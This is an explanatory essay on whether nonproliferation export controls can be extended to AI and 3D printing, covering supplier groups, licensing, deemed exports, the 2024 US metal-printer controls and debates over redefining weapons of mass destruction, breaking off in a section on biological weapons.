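# Extending weapons-of-mass-destruction nonproliferation controls to AI and other emerging technologies: do they work, and do they harm innovation?

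## How nonproliferation governance works and what extending it would mean

Nonproliferation is the effort to keep weapons of mass destruction (WMD), and the means to make them, from reaching more states or groups. WMD are nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Governments pursue nonproliferation through treaties, inspections and export controls, which require a licence to provide certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign recipients. The system developed around physical things that are hard to make and fairly easy to recognise, such as enriched uranium, nerve-agent ingredients and missile engines.

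In 2018 the US Congress required the government to keep identifying "emerging" technologies to bring under export control. Emerging technologies are new, fast-changing and science-based, and their uses have not yet settled. AI is the most prominent example. Much of it is software, private companies develop it, and almost every industry has a use for it. Can rules written for uranium and chemical pumps work on AI, and how much does trying to apply them harm the economies that lead in it?

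### The treaties and the supplier groups

Three treaties set out the basic prohibitions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals in exchange for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Every other member agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepts inspectors who account for its nuclear material, and keeps a right to civil nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, and its ban covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it is listed (lawyers call this the general purpose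 criterion).

Customs officers need control lists, which define items by technical specification, to know which goods to stop, such as a particular pump. The governments whose companies make the relevant goods agree on these lists in four informal groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, followed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc.

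These groups cannot compel anyone. Wassenaar has 42 participating states, according to the WTO, and their commitments are political, not legally binding. They decide by consensus, so a single member can block a change. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, reported that several members have blocked every change in a given year to make an unrelated political point. Russia is a participant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. China and Russia both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which led Stewart (2022), in *Export Control and Emerging Technology Control in an Era of Strategic Competition*, to wonder whether the groups can still coordinate anything now that export controls increasingly serve great-power rivalry.

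UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, partly fills the gap left by this uneven membership. It requires every UN member to outlaw WMD activity by non-state groups and to maintain its own export controls. Stewart thinks the resolution may explain why controls on WMD uses are common worldwide while controls on ordinary military uses have lagged.

Each government then writes the agreed lists into national law. The UK government (2025) marks each entry with a letter to show its origin: A for the Australia Group, N for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, and W for Wassenaar.

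### One licence application

Suppose an American manufacturer receives an order for a 500-litre glass-lined reaction vessel from a pesticide company in a country outside the Australia Group. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, administers the rules for such a sale. Under BIS's *Part 736*, the exporter's duties depend on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use, and on any supporting conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.

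The exporter first checks the vessel against the control list. The American list uses the Australia Group's entry for reaction vessels, which covers those larger than 100 litres and smaller than 20,000 litres with inner surfaces made of glass or one of several other corrosion-resistant materials. This vessel is covered because it holds 500 litres and is lined with glass, whereas an ordinary stainless-steel vessel of the same size would not be. The main appeal of control lists is that an entry like this doesn't depend on anyone's intentions and an engineer with a data sheet can apply it in minutes.

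The exporter next looks up the destination on BIS's Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control. An X in the relevant cell means that the exporter needs a licence, unless a standing BIS exception removes the requirement. No exception does so here, so the company applies for a licence.

Officials then have to assess the buyer. In its collected guidance for members, the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) recommends checking whether the quantity is plausible, whether the equipment suits the stated purpose, whether the people in the transaction are reliable, and whether another government has already refused them. The buyer also signs an end-use certificate, a promise about what it will do with the goods. People forge these certificates, and the Wassenaar Arrangement warns its members not to treat one as a substitute for a full risk assessment. The guidance also lists warning signs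 for the seller. These include a customer who barely understands the product, turns down routine installation and training, or offers full payment in advance, and a stated end user whose usual business is freight forwarding.

If the customer had asked for an 80-litre vessel, it would have fallen below the threshold and no list entry would have applied. The sale could still need a licence under the catch-all control, which covers unlisted items when a weapons use or user is suspected. American exporters may not knowingly send any item under BIS's jurisdiction to a prohibited end use or end user without a licence. A separate rule bars US persons from supporting chemical or biological weapons work anywhere in the world, even with goods outside BIS's jurisdiction. The catch-all applies below every threshold, but only when the exporter knows or suspects a weapons link, or when a government with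 better intelligence informs it of one.

The officials then approve the sale, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. Conditions may include proof of delivery and a ban on resale without consent. Some governments also check the goods in person afterwards. The Wassenaar Arrangement acknowledges that these visits depend on the recipient's agreement, that no one can enforce them, and that their value lies in what officials learn from them for the next application.

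### Knowledge, people and published work

Technology can leave a country without passing through a port, in an emailed design file or an engineer's conversation abroad. Export law calls these intangible transfers and in principle treats them like shipments, but enforcement is harder. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that authorities see far less of such transfers and must rely on methods such as audits with digital forensics. Some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

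American law goes further by also controlling "deemed exports". Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. A laboratory in Texas that walks a visiting foreign engineer through controlled process specifications has therefore exported them. The destination is the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. BIS's *Deemed Exports* says that permanent US residents and people with protected status are exempt. It lists universities and high-technology research institutions among the typical users of deemed export licences. Export controls therefore partly determine whom these institutions can hire and what their staff can show a colleague.

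Two exemptions limit how far the rules reach into science. BIS's *Part 734* excludes "published" technology or software, meaning that its owner has made it available to the public without restriction, for instance by posting it on an open website. It also excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. The research exemption covers only results, so controlled technology that a laboratory receives to do the research stays controlled. A finding also comes back under the rules once a company decides to keep it proprietary.

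BIS still controls some encryption software after it is published, as well as published files that a machine can turn directly into a gun. In both cases the file functions as the hazardous object, or nearly so, and regulators evidently concluded that publication alone should not exempt it.

AI models fit this arrangement poorly. If a developer posts its model weights (the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, make up a working AI model) for anyone to download, they are published and therefore exempt, although a government could still license equivalent weights that a competitor keeps on its own servers. The exemption protects open science, but it also covers the copies that nobody can recall.

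The older list entries cover little, even for unpublished models. Software is controlled if a list names it or if it was specially designed or modified for a controlled item, and technology only if it is "required" for the item's controlled performance. According to Brockmann's analysis for SIPRI, most basic machine-learning algorithms have too many applications to meet that test. Stewart proposed controlling training data and trained models built for a specific military or WMD purpose, such as spotting tanks in aerial video. That approach is workable but narrow, because a general model that can discuss pesticide chemistry and nerve-agent chemistry equally well would fall under such rules only through the catch-all, and only if the exporter had reason to suspect the customer. A government would need a new kind of rule to control such a model in any other way.

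### Three claims in dispute

Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* that the old nonproliferation tools no longer fit, for four reasons. Emerging technologies are largely intangible. Private firms drive their development and often resist government control. The security concerns extend past WMD to conventional warfare. The leading countries are economically entangled as well as hostile, so they struggle to agree on what the danger is. The paper expects denying access to fail for technologies that are almost entirely software, though it may work for a while where hardware depends on a chokepoint, a scarce input that few suppliers control. It also judges that past controls "slowed but rarely stopped" determined proliferators, and calls denial a stopgap at best.

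Gallagher and colleagues charted five technologies by how feasible and how desirable it would be to control them. Only hypersonic missiles rated well on both, and then only if the aim was to limit the number of countries that have them. AI as a whole was not among the five, but they judged that the most powerful stakeholders, as of June 2023, would call controls on it neither feasible nor desirable. They concede that their placements are subjective. Evans's argument is more conditional. He considers export controls valuable where officials can define the item, can tell whom to keep it from, and can stop the transfer. Where those conditions fail, he would use another tool.

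A second claim is that governments should redefine the threat and change how they govern it. The legal categories of WMD date from a time when mass harm required a bomb, a pathogen or a poison. SIPRI points out that existing treaties and supplier groups give licensing officers clear grounds to refuse an AI model bound for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. But states have never agreed which other military and security uses of AI deserve similar treatment. Gallagher and colleagues favour what they call cooperative management, in which states share a technology under agreed rules of use, with enough transparency to catch cheating. They consider this the more durable approach in the nuclear case but find it hard to imagine in the current political climate, which is a serious objection to any plan that depends on it.

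The third claim is that strict controls would damage the countries that impose them. *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, forecast that American firms could lose between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in export sales over five years, depending on how restrictive the controls were, with 18,000 to 74,000 jobs at risk. ITIF argued that export sales pay for research into the next generation of products, and that every sale an American firm loses goes to a foreign competitor, so lost exports would weaken American firms and fund their rivals. It accepted that protecting national security was a worthy aim. However, its forecast was made before the rules existed, its highest estimates are about four times its lowest, and it did not put a value on any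 security the controls might provide.

Congress had the same worry when it passed the 2018 law (50 U.S.C. § 4817). When officials choose which emerging technologies to control, they must consider how far foreign countries have developed them, how controls would affect their development in the United States, and how well controls would limit their spread. The State Department must also propose each chosen technology to the relevant supplier group. If the group has not listed it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether unilateral U.S. controls are still warranted.

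### Four questions for every case

The claims are too general to settle in the abstract. They become testable when four questions meet a particular technology:

1. Can regulators define the item?
2. Can they withhold it, given what foreign suppliers offer?
3. Can they check compliance?
4. What does the control cost in lost sales, research funds, talent, scientific exchange and foreign substitution?

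**Definition.** Wassenaar members are supposed to list a dual-use item only after considering whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. Evans adds that a good definition must exclude harmless objects, must not serve as a blueprint, and must stay valid for at least as long as it takes to change the list. He uses computers to show how hard the last condition is to meet. CoCom's 1954 list covered all electronic computers other than office calculators. By the 1980s officials were regularly rewriting the definition as new designs fell outside it, and they eventually settled on "composite theoretical performance", a measure that no company used and that manufacturers had to calculate specially. Wassenaar inherited this measure. A change took about two years to get from proposal to national law, and performance was likely to double in roughly that time, so officials had to guess where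 the market would be. Networking then let people build a supercomputer out of ordinary machines, which made a threshold for a single machine mostly meaningless.

**Withholding.** Foreign availability means that the buyer can get an equivalent item from a supplier outside the control. Under the American test, set out in BIS's *Part 768*, the foreign item must be of comparable quality, actually obtainable by the country in question, from a non-US source, and in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. If the Commerce Secretary finds that all four conditions are met, the national-security control is lifted, unless the President overrides the finding and seeks to persuade the foreign supplier's government to end that availability. The procedure does not cover controls imposed on other grounds, such as chemical and biological weapons. The text is also out of date, since in mid-2026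 it still counted Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all NATO members since 2004, among the "controlled countries".

Controlling a widely available item can still be useful. The Australia Group lists the tetanus bacterium, which it acknowledges is ubiquitous, because past weapons programmes have acquired it. Evans interprets the listing as a way to monitor people who go out of their way to buy the bacterium, rather than to keep anyone from obtaining it.

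**Compliance.** Checking compliance with controls on any technology depends on what an outsider could observe, such as a shipment, a building, a purchase record or a pattern of use, and on whether anyone has the right to look. An inspector can ask to see the reaction vessel in the pesticide plant. A copied file is harder to check because the original stays where it was and the recipient can copy it again.

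Lost sales are the easiest cost of export controls to count. It is harder to measure the loss when a researcher takes a job elsewhere because of a deemed-export delay, or when a joint project never starts. Substitution may cause the largest losses over time, since a cut-off customer has a strong incentive to build its own industry, and Gallagher and colleagues found that past denial efforts did spur such development.

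An invented example shows how availability and cost interact. A company sells 100 laboratory instruments a year to one country at $1 million each and spends 15% of its revenue on research. Its government bans the sales. A foreign rival makes an equally good instrument, has spare capacity, and charges $1.05 million. The buyer still gets 100 instruments a year but pays $5 million more. The company loses $100 million in annual revenue, which cuts its research budget by $15 million. The rival gains $105 million in revenue and, if it also spends 15% on research, adds $15.75 million to its research budget. If the rival can build only 30 instruments a year, the company still loses $100 million, but the buyer gets 70 fewer instruments. Whether that justifies the loss depends on what the buyer meant to do with them.

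## 3D printing and the argument that control lists no longer fit

3D printing, or additive manufacturing, builds an object layer by layer from a digital file. The technology dates from the 1980s. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen (2026), in *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, attribute its later spread to expired patents, better machines and lower costs. Export-control specialists worry about 3D printing because control lists restrict particular parts, machine tools and materials, whereas one printer can make many different parts from digital files. The technology is a good test of the claim that lists no longer fit, because the design is digital but production still requires metal, heat and machinery.

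### Two ways to make a controlled part

Suppose a government wants steel components for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists such components, so its members should not export them without a licence. The government could instead make them domestically with a precision machine tool, which cuts metal to shape, or obtain a design file and print them.

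A printing job has four steps. A designer models the part in computer-aided design software. A "slicer" program then divides the model into layers and sets the machine's temperature, speed and movements. The printer builds the part, and workers finish it, which may involve removing supports, heat-treating, machining or polishing.

| What the buyer needs | With a listed machine tool | With an unlisted printer |
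|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawings of a listed part need a licence | The file needs the same licence, but an email passes no customs post |
| Machine | The seller needs a licence because the tool meets the list's accuracy threshold | The seller needs a licence only if it knows or suspects a weapons use |
| Metal | Some special steels need a licence | Some special powders need a licence |
| Skill | A machinist has to know how to cut the part | The file holds some of that knowledge |
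| Finishing and testing | Skilled staff and measuring equipment | The same, and often heat treatment and machining as well |

The law covers 3D-printing files because, according to SIPRI, all four supplier groups require their members to control intangible transfers. The control fails because officials rarely see the emails that carry these files.

Regulators can define a dangerous machine tool by its accuracy, but 3D printers are harder to define. The same printer could make aircraft brackets or, from a different file, a centrifuge component, and nothing on its data sheet would distinguish the two uses. A control-list entry broad enough to cover every capable printer would also cover equipment that the medical, car and aerospace industries use every day. The concern is mainly about metal printers, however. SIPRI's *3D Printing and Missile Technology Controls* (2017) identified the printing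 of metals and alloys as the most significant proliferation challenge, and the cheap desktop machines that hobbyists buy print plastic.

Controls on metal powder hold up better because the powder has to be physically shipped. The old controls on precise machine tools may even become relevant again, since printed parts that need precise machining still require those tools.

### The National Defense University study

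The most sweeping version of the argument came from a multi-year study at the US military's National Defense University, called Emergence and Convergence. Bajema and DiEuliis (2017) set out the study's starting point in *Peril and Promise*, after a two-day workshop in October 2016 with about 100 people from government, universities, industry and non-profits. The study focused on the five technologies expected to matter most for WMD: 3D printing, advanced robotics, nanotechnology, nuclear technology and synthetic biology. It covered AI only as a component of robotics.

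The university also began an expert survey using the Delphi method, in which specialists answer repeated rounds of questions until their views converge. Of about 3,500 people invited, 120 (about 3.4%) completed the first round. Bajema and DiEuliis note that Delphi studies do not aim for statistical significance. The survey was still under way when they published, so their conclusions about governance rest on the workshop and their own judgement.

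Bajema and DiEuliis compare the new technologies with nuclear power in their governance chapter. Nuclear technology began as a military project that happened to have civilian uses, and its legitimate users are a small group that governments can identify. Private firms and individuals drive the newer technologies, and so many people have legitimate uses for them that misuse has become hard to detect. Digital formats make the technologies harder to contain, and they change faster than policy does. Officials therefore have less time than they once did to impose any top-down control before the technology is everywhere. Bajema and DiEuliis add that existing tools do not address technologies that are strategically important but do not cause mass destruction.

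They conclude that attempts to control emerging technologies as governments control nuclear technology are "destined for failure", and that WMD worries should be one consideration within a wider technology policy. They left the design of that policy to the study's later stages. They also concede that governments have handled even the easy case badly. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a licence for laser enrichment of uranium, it did not consider the risk of proliferation. Digital files played no part in that failure, and controls better suited to the technology would not have prevented it.

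Bajema (2018) developed the argument in *WMD in the Digital Age* around the idea of "embedded expertise". Weapons programmes have always depended on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Bajema argues that a build file designed and tested by engineers contains some of this knowledge, so a less skilled person can load the powder and press print. Selling the file again costs almost nothing, which might tempt an underpaid weapons scientist.

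To illustrate this, Bajema reimagines the network of A.Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from a Dutch employer in 1975, worked on Pakistan's bomb, and later sold parts and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network collapsed because it had to ship parts. The CIA infiltrated a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts. In August 2003 intelligence agencies followed several containers of these parts to Dubai, where the network relabelled them "used machinery" and loaded them onto a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. With Germany's permission, officials diverted the ship to Italy and found the parts. In Bajema's version, Khan orders single parts, scans them and emails the files to small workshops around the world. No ship carries finished components, and if the police close one workshop, another takes over its files.

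A scan records an object's shape but not how it works mechanically, a weakness in the scenario that Bajema and DiEuliis had themselves identified a year earlier. To copy a complex device, someone would have to take it apart, scan each piece and assemble the copies.

A 2013 case supports Bajema's point about how quickly files spread. Defense Distributed, a group led by the law student Cody Wilson, posted the design of a plastic pistol that would fire a .22 calibre bullet. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department used its arms-export rules to have it removed. Copies remained on other sites, and the crackdown pushed enthusiasts into an anonymous community that used encrypted files, which governments find harder to monitor.

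Bajema inferred that the point of intervention has moved from states and manufacturers to individuals. In this account, applying the old controls would fail and would also damage America's position as a market leader, so policymakers should reconsider how they counter WMD and possibly how they define it. The pistol case shows that a government could not recall a plastic gun design, which gives some support to the claim that the old controls would fail. It offers little evidence about centrifuges and none about market share.

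### Why the lists fall behind

Nelson's *Innovation acceleration, digitization, and the crisis of nonproliferation systems* (2021) focuses on the control lists themselves, and *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (2022) gives a shorter account. Nelson spoke at the 2016 workshop and later held a fellowship at the same university centre, so the two arguments are not fully independent.

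Nelson identifies three pressures on the lists. New technologies appear faster than the supplier groups' committees of technologists and diplomats can describe them. Weapons technology is also becoming digital, since engineers now store older designs as files and some new tools, such as malware, have no physical form. Together these changes spread technology more widely and let states keep a latent capability, which is the ability to build a weapon they have not yet built.

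In the past, governments closed such gaps by adding a new agreement or updating a list. Nelson doubts that such fixes can keep up, and uses a 2013 change to the Wassenaar list as a warning. Members wanted to stop repressive governments from buying software that breaks into computers. The proposed American rules were so broad that they also covered tools for testing and patching networks. Companies protested that they could no longer share information about threats or pay researchers abroad for reporting flaws. The US government had to renegotiate and eventually obtained narrower controls.

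Nelson wants to keep the control lists but update them more quickly. Nelson also proposes involving industry continuously, increasing communication between the supplier groups, and focusing on threats instead of particular technologies.

The four obstacles that Gallagher and colleagues named in 2023 apply unevenly to 3D printing. Design files are intangible, but printers and powder are physical goods. Private industry drives the technology. Its military uses so far are mostly conventional, which puts it outside the traditional WMD case for controls. Relations among the supplier countries are poor, and Russia can veto decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Gallagher and colleagues also describe a timing dilemma. A young technology is easier to restrict because few people have it, but officials cannot yet be sure what it will do and struggle to monitor the research. By the time the danger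 is clear, the technology has spread, and controls work only if every country that has it takes part.

### Writing the American list

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forced American officials to confront that dilemma by requiring them to identify both emerging and "foundational" technologies. "Foundational" roughly meant established technologies that rivals still needed, but the Act gave no technical specification for either term.

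In November 2018 BIS published 14 broad categories of emerging technology as candidates for control, including AI, 3D printing, quantum computing, hypersonics and brain-computer interfaces. These categories are much less specific than a control-list entry such as the one for reaction vessels. An exporter cannot tell from the category "robotics", for example, which motors need a licence.

BIS then needed details that were known mostly to developers, who had reason to fear that speaking up would bring restrictions. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, responded to the 2018 notice with *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, which urged the government's technical advisory committee to become a place where developers could raise concerns without fear of immediate controls.

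BIS made progress one technology at a time. In October 2021, almost three years after the first notice, it was still asking the public whether and how to control brain-computer interfaces. In that request, reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021), BIS explained, somewhat circularly, that some worrying items were not yet on any list "because they are emerging technologies". In May 2022 BIS stopped trying to sort technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" and began calling them all "Section 1758 technologies", after the relevant part of the Act.

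Controls were difficult to draft, and only one of the five technologies that Gallagher and colleagues charted was both feasible and desirable to control. Many officials wanted controls on computer vision, the software that interprets images, but it had already spread too widely to control. Quantum sensing still had chokepoints where controls could work, but it posed no danger clear enough to outweigh its commercial promise.

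### What governments now control in 3D printing

The United States added metal printers to its control list on 6 September 2024, almost six years after the 2018 notice. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) created entry 2B910 for equipment that makes metal or metal-alloy components and meets certain technical parameters. Companion entries cover software and technology for developing or producing the machines. Because these entries control printers, whether an exporter needs a licence for a part's design file still depends on whether a list covers the part.

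An exporter needs a licence to send a listed printer to any country, unless an exception applies. Countries that adopt equivalent controls can qualify for an exception. BIS presumes approval of licence applications for a group of mostly allied countries. It presumes denial for countries of national-security concern or under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and judges the rest case by case.

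When BIS issued the rule, it acknowledged that the relevant supplier group had not yet agreed to these controls and said the United States would seek to have them added. In the meantime, it relied on parallel rules in like-minded countries. Ward, Townsend and Lo (2024) suggested in *Sweeping Changes in US Export Controls* that this might mark a turn away from the traditional groups. Relying on parallel rules gets around a Russian veto but leaves out any supplier country that chooses not to join. BIS justified the entry by citing the use of printed metal parts in military aircraft, missiles and propulsion systems, and the better weapons that more precise printers would make possible. Its explanation did not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

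The same rule shows how officials treat possible harm to an industry when they have little information about it. The rule also covered quantum computing, where temporary residents earn more than half of the relevant American degrees. BIS judged that requiring deemed-export licences for foreign staff would be "devastating" to that field, so it issued a general licence for quantum staff, with annual reporting. It had no comparable information about the 3D printing workforce, so it required licences there for people from the countries of concern, exempting existing employees, although nobody had shown that the printing industry could bear the restriction more easily.

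The European Union followed in 2025, adding 3D-printing machines and related materials to its own list. The Commission made the decision on 8 September, as part of a yearly revision that reflects decisions and commitments in the supplier groups (Helder, 2025, *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*). The revision drew on group lists from March, July and December 2024, according to the official *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), so changes took nine to eighteen months to get from a supplier group to a Commission decision. To cover gaps in the list, the EU's 2021 regulation had already expanded the mechanism for controlling unlisted items, including emerging technologies (SIPRI, 2021).

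Grand-Clément and Reinertsen reported that by May 2026 Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the EU all controlled certain high-end printers, materials and related technology. But they found the controls uneven and the guidance on intangible transfers unclear. Nelson was right that a printer escapes regulation until someone lists it. Governments slowly listed the most capable printers, but these additions do not make emailed files easier to detect.

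### What a printer still cannot do

The importance of an unseen file depends on what its recipient can make from it. Grand-Clément and Reinertsen found that armed forces mainly print parts and components, not complete weapons. Quality varies from one print to the next, certification is difficult, advanced machines need skilled operators, and the process suits small runs better than mass production. They describe a notable gap between what printing can produce and what militaries rely on for critical jobs. A secret programme without test ranges would have more reason than well-funded armed forces to hesitate before trusting a printed part.

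The nuclear core of a weapon is harder to print. Bajema and DiEuliis explain that the method is impractical because the powder bed of a laser printer would have to hold several critical masses of material. They consider printing the non-nuclear components much more realistic. The Kansas City plant, part of the American nuclear weapons complex, used 30 inexpensive desktop printers for prototypes and saved $10 million in development costs. But the United States was already experienced in building nuclear weapons, and in 2017 Bajema and DiEuliis described printing's contribution to new WMD programmes as mostly theoretical.

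Printed guns, by contrast, are now durable enough for criminals and terrorists to use, although they generally remain less reliable than factory-made ones. UNIDIR has documented armed groups in Myanmar that depend on printing for small arms, munitions and some drone parts. The case against control lists is therefore strongest for simple weapons that one person can finish and test, and weakens as weapons become more complex.

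### First effects and net effects

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, thinks most people in this debate measure the wrong thing. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), he divides the spread of a technology into four stages. New users gain access to it (diffusion), put it to work (adoption) and rebuild their existing systems around it (integration), and then other countries react (stabilisation). A leaked design file achieves only diffusion. Missing tacit knowledge, a weak industrial base or bad management can stop a programme at adoption or integration, and sabotage, better monitoring or new export controls can later undo whatever progress it makes. Montgomery expects emerging technologies to have a small net effect on nuclear proliferation.

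The main evidence is again the Khan network, but Montgomery draws the opposite conclusion from Bajema. Urenco, the European enrichment company, had already abandoned the centrifuge design that Khan stole. The plans were incomplete and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to pursue the stolen one. Montgomery cites Scott Kemp's estimate that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves. Iran and Libya inherited the same difficulties. Because all the network's customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies that learned to recognise one programme's purchases could recognise the others'. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed proliferation overall.

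That conclusion depends on a guess about how quickly these countries would have advanced without Khan, and it fits North Korea poorly. North Korea chose a better Pakistani design, began making the parts domestically, probably by 2009, and so enlarged its stockpile. Montgomery answers that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium and owed nothing material to Khan.

Montgomery disagrees more sharply with Bajema about detection. Shipments of parts exposed Khan's network, and printing might remove such shipments from view. Montgomery replies that other evidence would take their place. Orders for maraging steel powder, a high-strength alloy, would attract attention as orders for aluminium tubes once did, and a hall of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as a hall of ordinary ones. Emailed files, if intercepted, would even reveal the recipient's intent. The points about powder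 and heat are persuasive, but the one about emails assumes an interception capability that export-control authorities lack.

Montgomery also reports no evidence that 3D printing has increased the risk of WMD proliferation. The study cited for this is from 2017, so it could not assess the printers available in 2026.

The barriers he describes apply only partly to AI. A programme with a centrifuge design file still needs powder, a printer, a furnace and a test bench, and it can fail at each of these steps. Someone who copies an AI model's weights needs little more than suitable computers to run it. But if they want the model's help with a weapon, they still have to do the physical work of making the weapon.

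Controls are among the reactions that keep the net effect small, so the argument about net effects is not a case for dropping them. Montgomery recommends controls on specialised printers that can make large, complex components, which the United States had already begun to impose with its 2024 rule. But the net effect of controls also depends on their drawbacks. A licence requirement may signal to buyers that a machine is worth having, and refusing a licence gives up the leverage over a dependent customer and the chance to monitor how the machine is used.

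## Redefining weapons of mass destruction, and the chemical weapons treaty as a model

Adding printers and powders to control lists changes which items governments watch, but it doesn't change the definition of WMD. Some specialists want to widen that definition too.

### The 1948 definition and its rivals

The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon "comparable in destructive effect". The General Assembly reaffirmed it in 1977, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a page from UNRCPD, one of the UN's regional disarmament centres. A new weapon could therefore qualify without any change to the wording.

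So far none has. The Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, ran a committee on new types of WMD from 1979 to 1992, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The UN General Assembly still occasionally passes a resolution that asks the Conference to keep watch and to recommend negotiations if a new type appears, which commits states to little. The 2017 version kept the 1948 definition. The United States cast the only vote against the 2008 version, arguing that no new WMD had appeared since 1948 and that existing problems deserved the attention. A later version won 177 votes in committee, according to a Belarusian foreign ministry statement in SB News' *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*.

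National governments have been less restrained in how they define weapons of mass destruction. Seth Carus of the National Defense University surveyed official usage and found 20 definitions within the US government. *A Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategy for the 21st Century* (2021), an article on American strategy by Mauroni, Kallenborn, Carus and a fourth author, draws on that survey. The Defense and State Departments count nuclear weapons and a defined list of chemical and biological agents. The FBI counts any chemical or biological substance used to harm people, as well as high explosives. Federal prosecutors accordingly charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction after two pressure-cooker bombs killed three people in 2013.

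Most definitions rest on one of four tests: effect (how much a weapon destroys), agent (whether it belongs to a named class), purpose (what someone intends to do with it), or capacity (whether a thing could cause mass harm even if nobody built it as a weapon). The table applies these tests to five cases, using the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists for the agent test and the purposes that the chemical and biological treaties prohibit for the purpose test.

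| Case | Effect | Agent | Purpose | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine stored at a waterworks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chlorine in a bomb dropped on a town | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ricin meant for one victim | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A large swarm of armed drones | Possibly | No | No, because neither treaty bans it | Yes |
| A general AI model | No | No | Only if someone supplies or uses it for a banned weapon | Possibly |

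The effect test lets the chlorine bomb through, and the capacity test condemns the waterworks. The recent proposals mostly lean towards capacity.

### Fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction

On 15 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14367, which designates illicit fentanyl and its "core precursor chemicals" as WMD. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), calls the drug "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic" because two milligrams can kill. It cites hundreds of thousands of overdose deaths and warns that an organised adversary could use fentanyl in a large attack. Under the order, the Attorney General must pursue trafficking cases and decide with the Secretary of War whether the military should lend resources to law enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security must use nonproliferation intelligence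 to trace smugglers.

The order defines illicit fentanyl as fentanyl that people make, sell, or hold for sale in violation of federal drug law. It therefore exempts a hospital's supply but treats a dealer's supply as a WMD even if the dealer does not intend to attack anyone. This definition does not fit any of the four tests neatly. The order was also not needed to prohibit attacks with fentanyl, which already violated the Chemical Weapons Convention.

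The practical value of designating fentanyl as a WMD is doubtful. According to Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?*, the Drug Enforcement Administration and other agencies said during Trump's first term that they already had adequate tools. The vague wording on precursors may be deliberate, since traffickers alter formulas to escape drug schedules, but it leaves companies and foreign governments unsure what they must control. Export controls on reaction vessels, by contrast, specify which linings and volumes need a licence. Brookings does see one productive use for the designation, which is extending the cargo screening that governments use against nuclear smuggling to cover fentanyl precursors.

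The larger worry is that the label could be used to justify other measures. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025) warned that it could open the way to militarised policing and abusive military action. The order came amid American military strikes on boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs (Beck, *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction*, 2025). Brookings adds that other synthetic opioids are deadlier than fentanyl, and that if governments began designating them too, controls on actual nuclear, chemical and biological weapons might weaken.

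### Microbes that eat concrete, and code as a weapon

A more careful proposal, on the Biological Weapons Convention, comes from *Redefining Biological Weapons* (Borkar, Kumar and Connors, 2025). It was written for a competition sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that does not necessarily share its views. The paper argues that the treaty's implicit focus on disease leaves two gaps.

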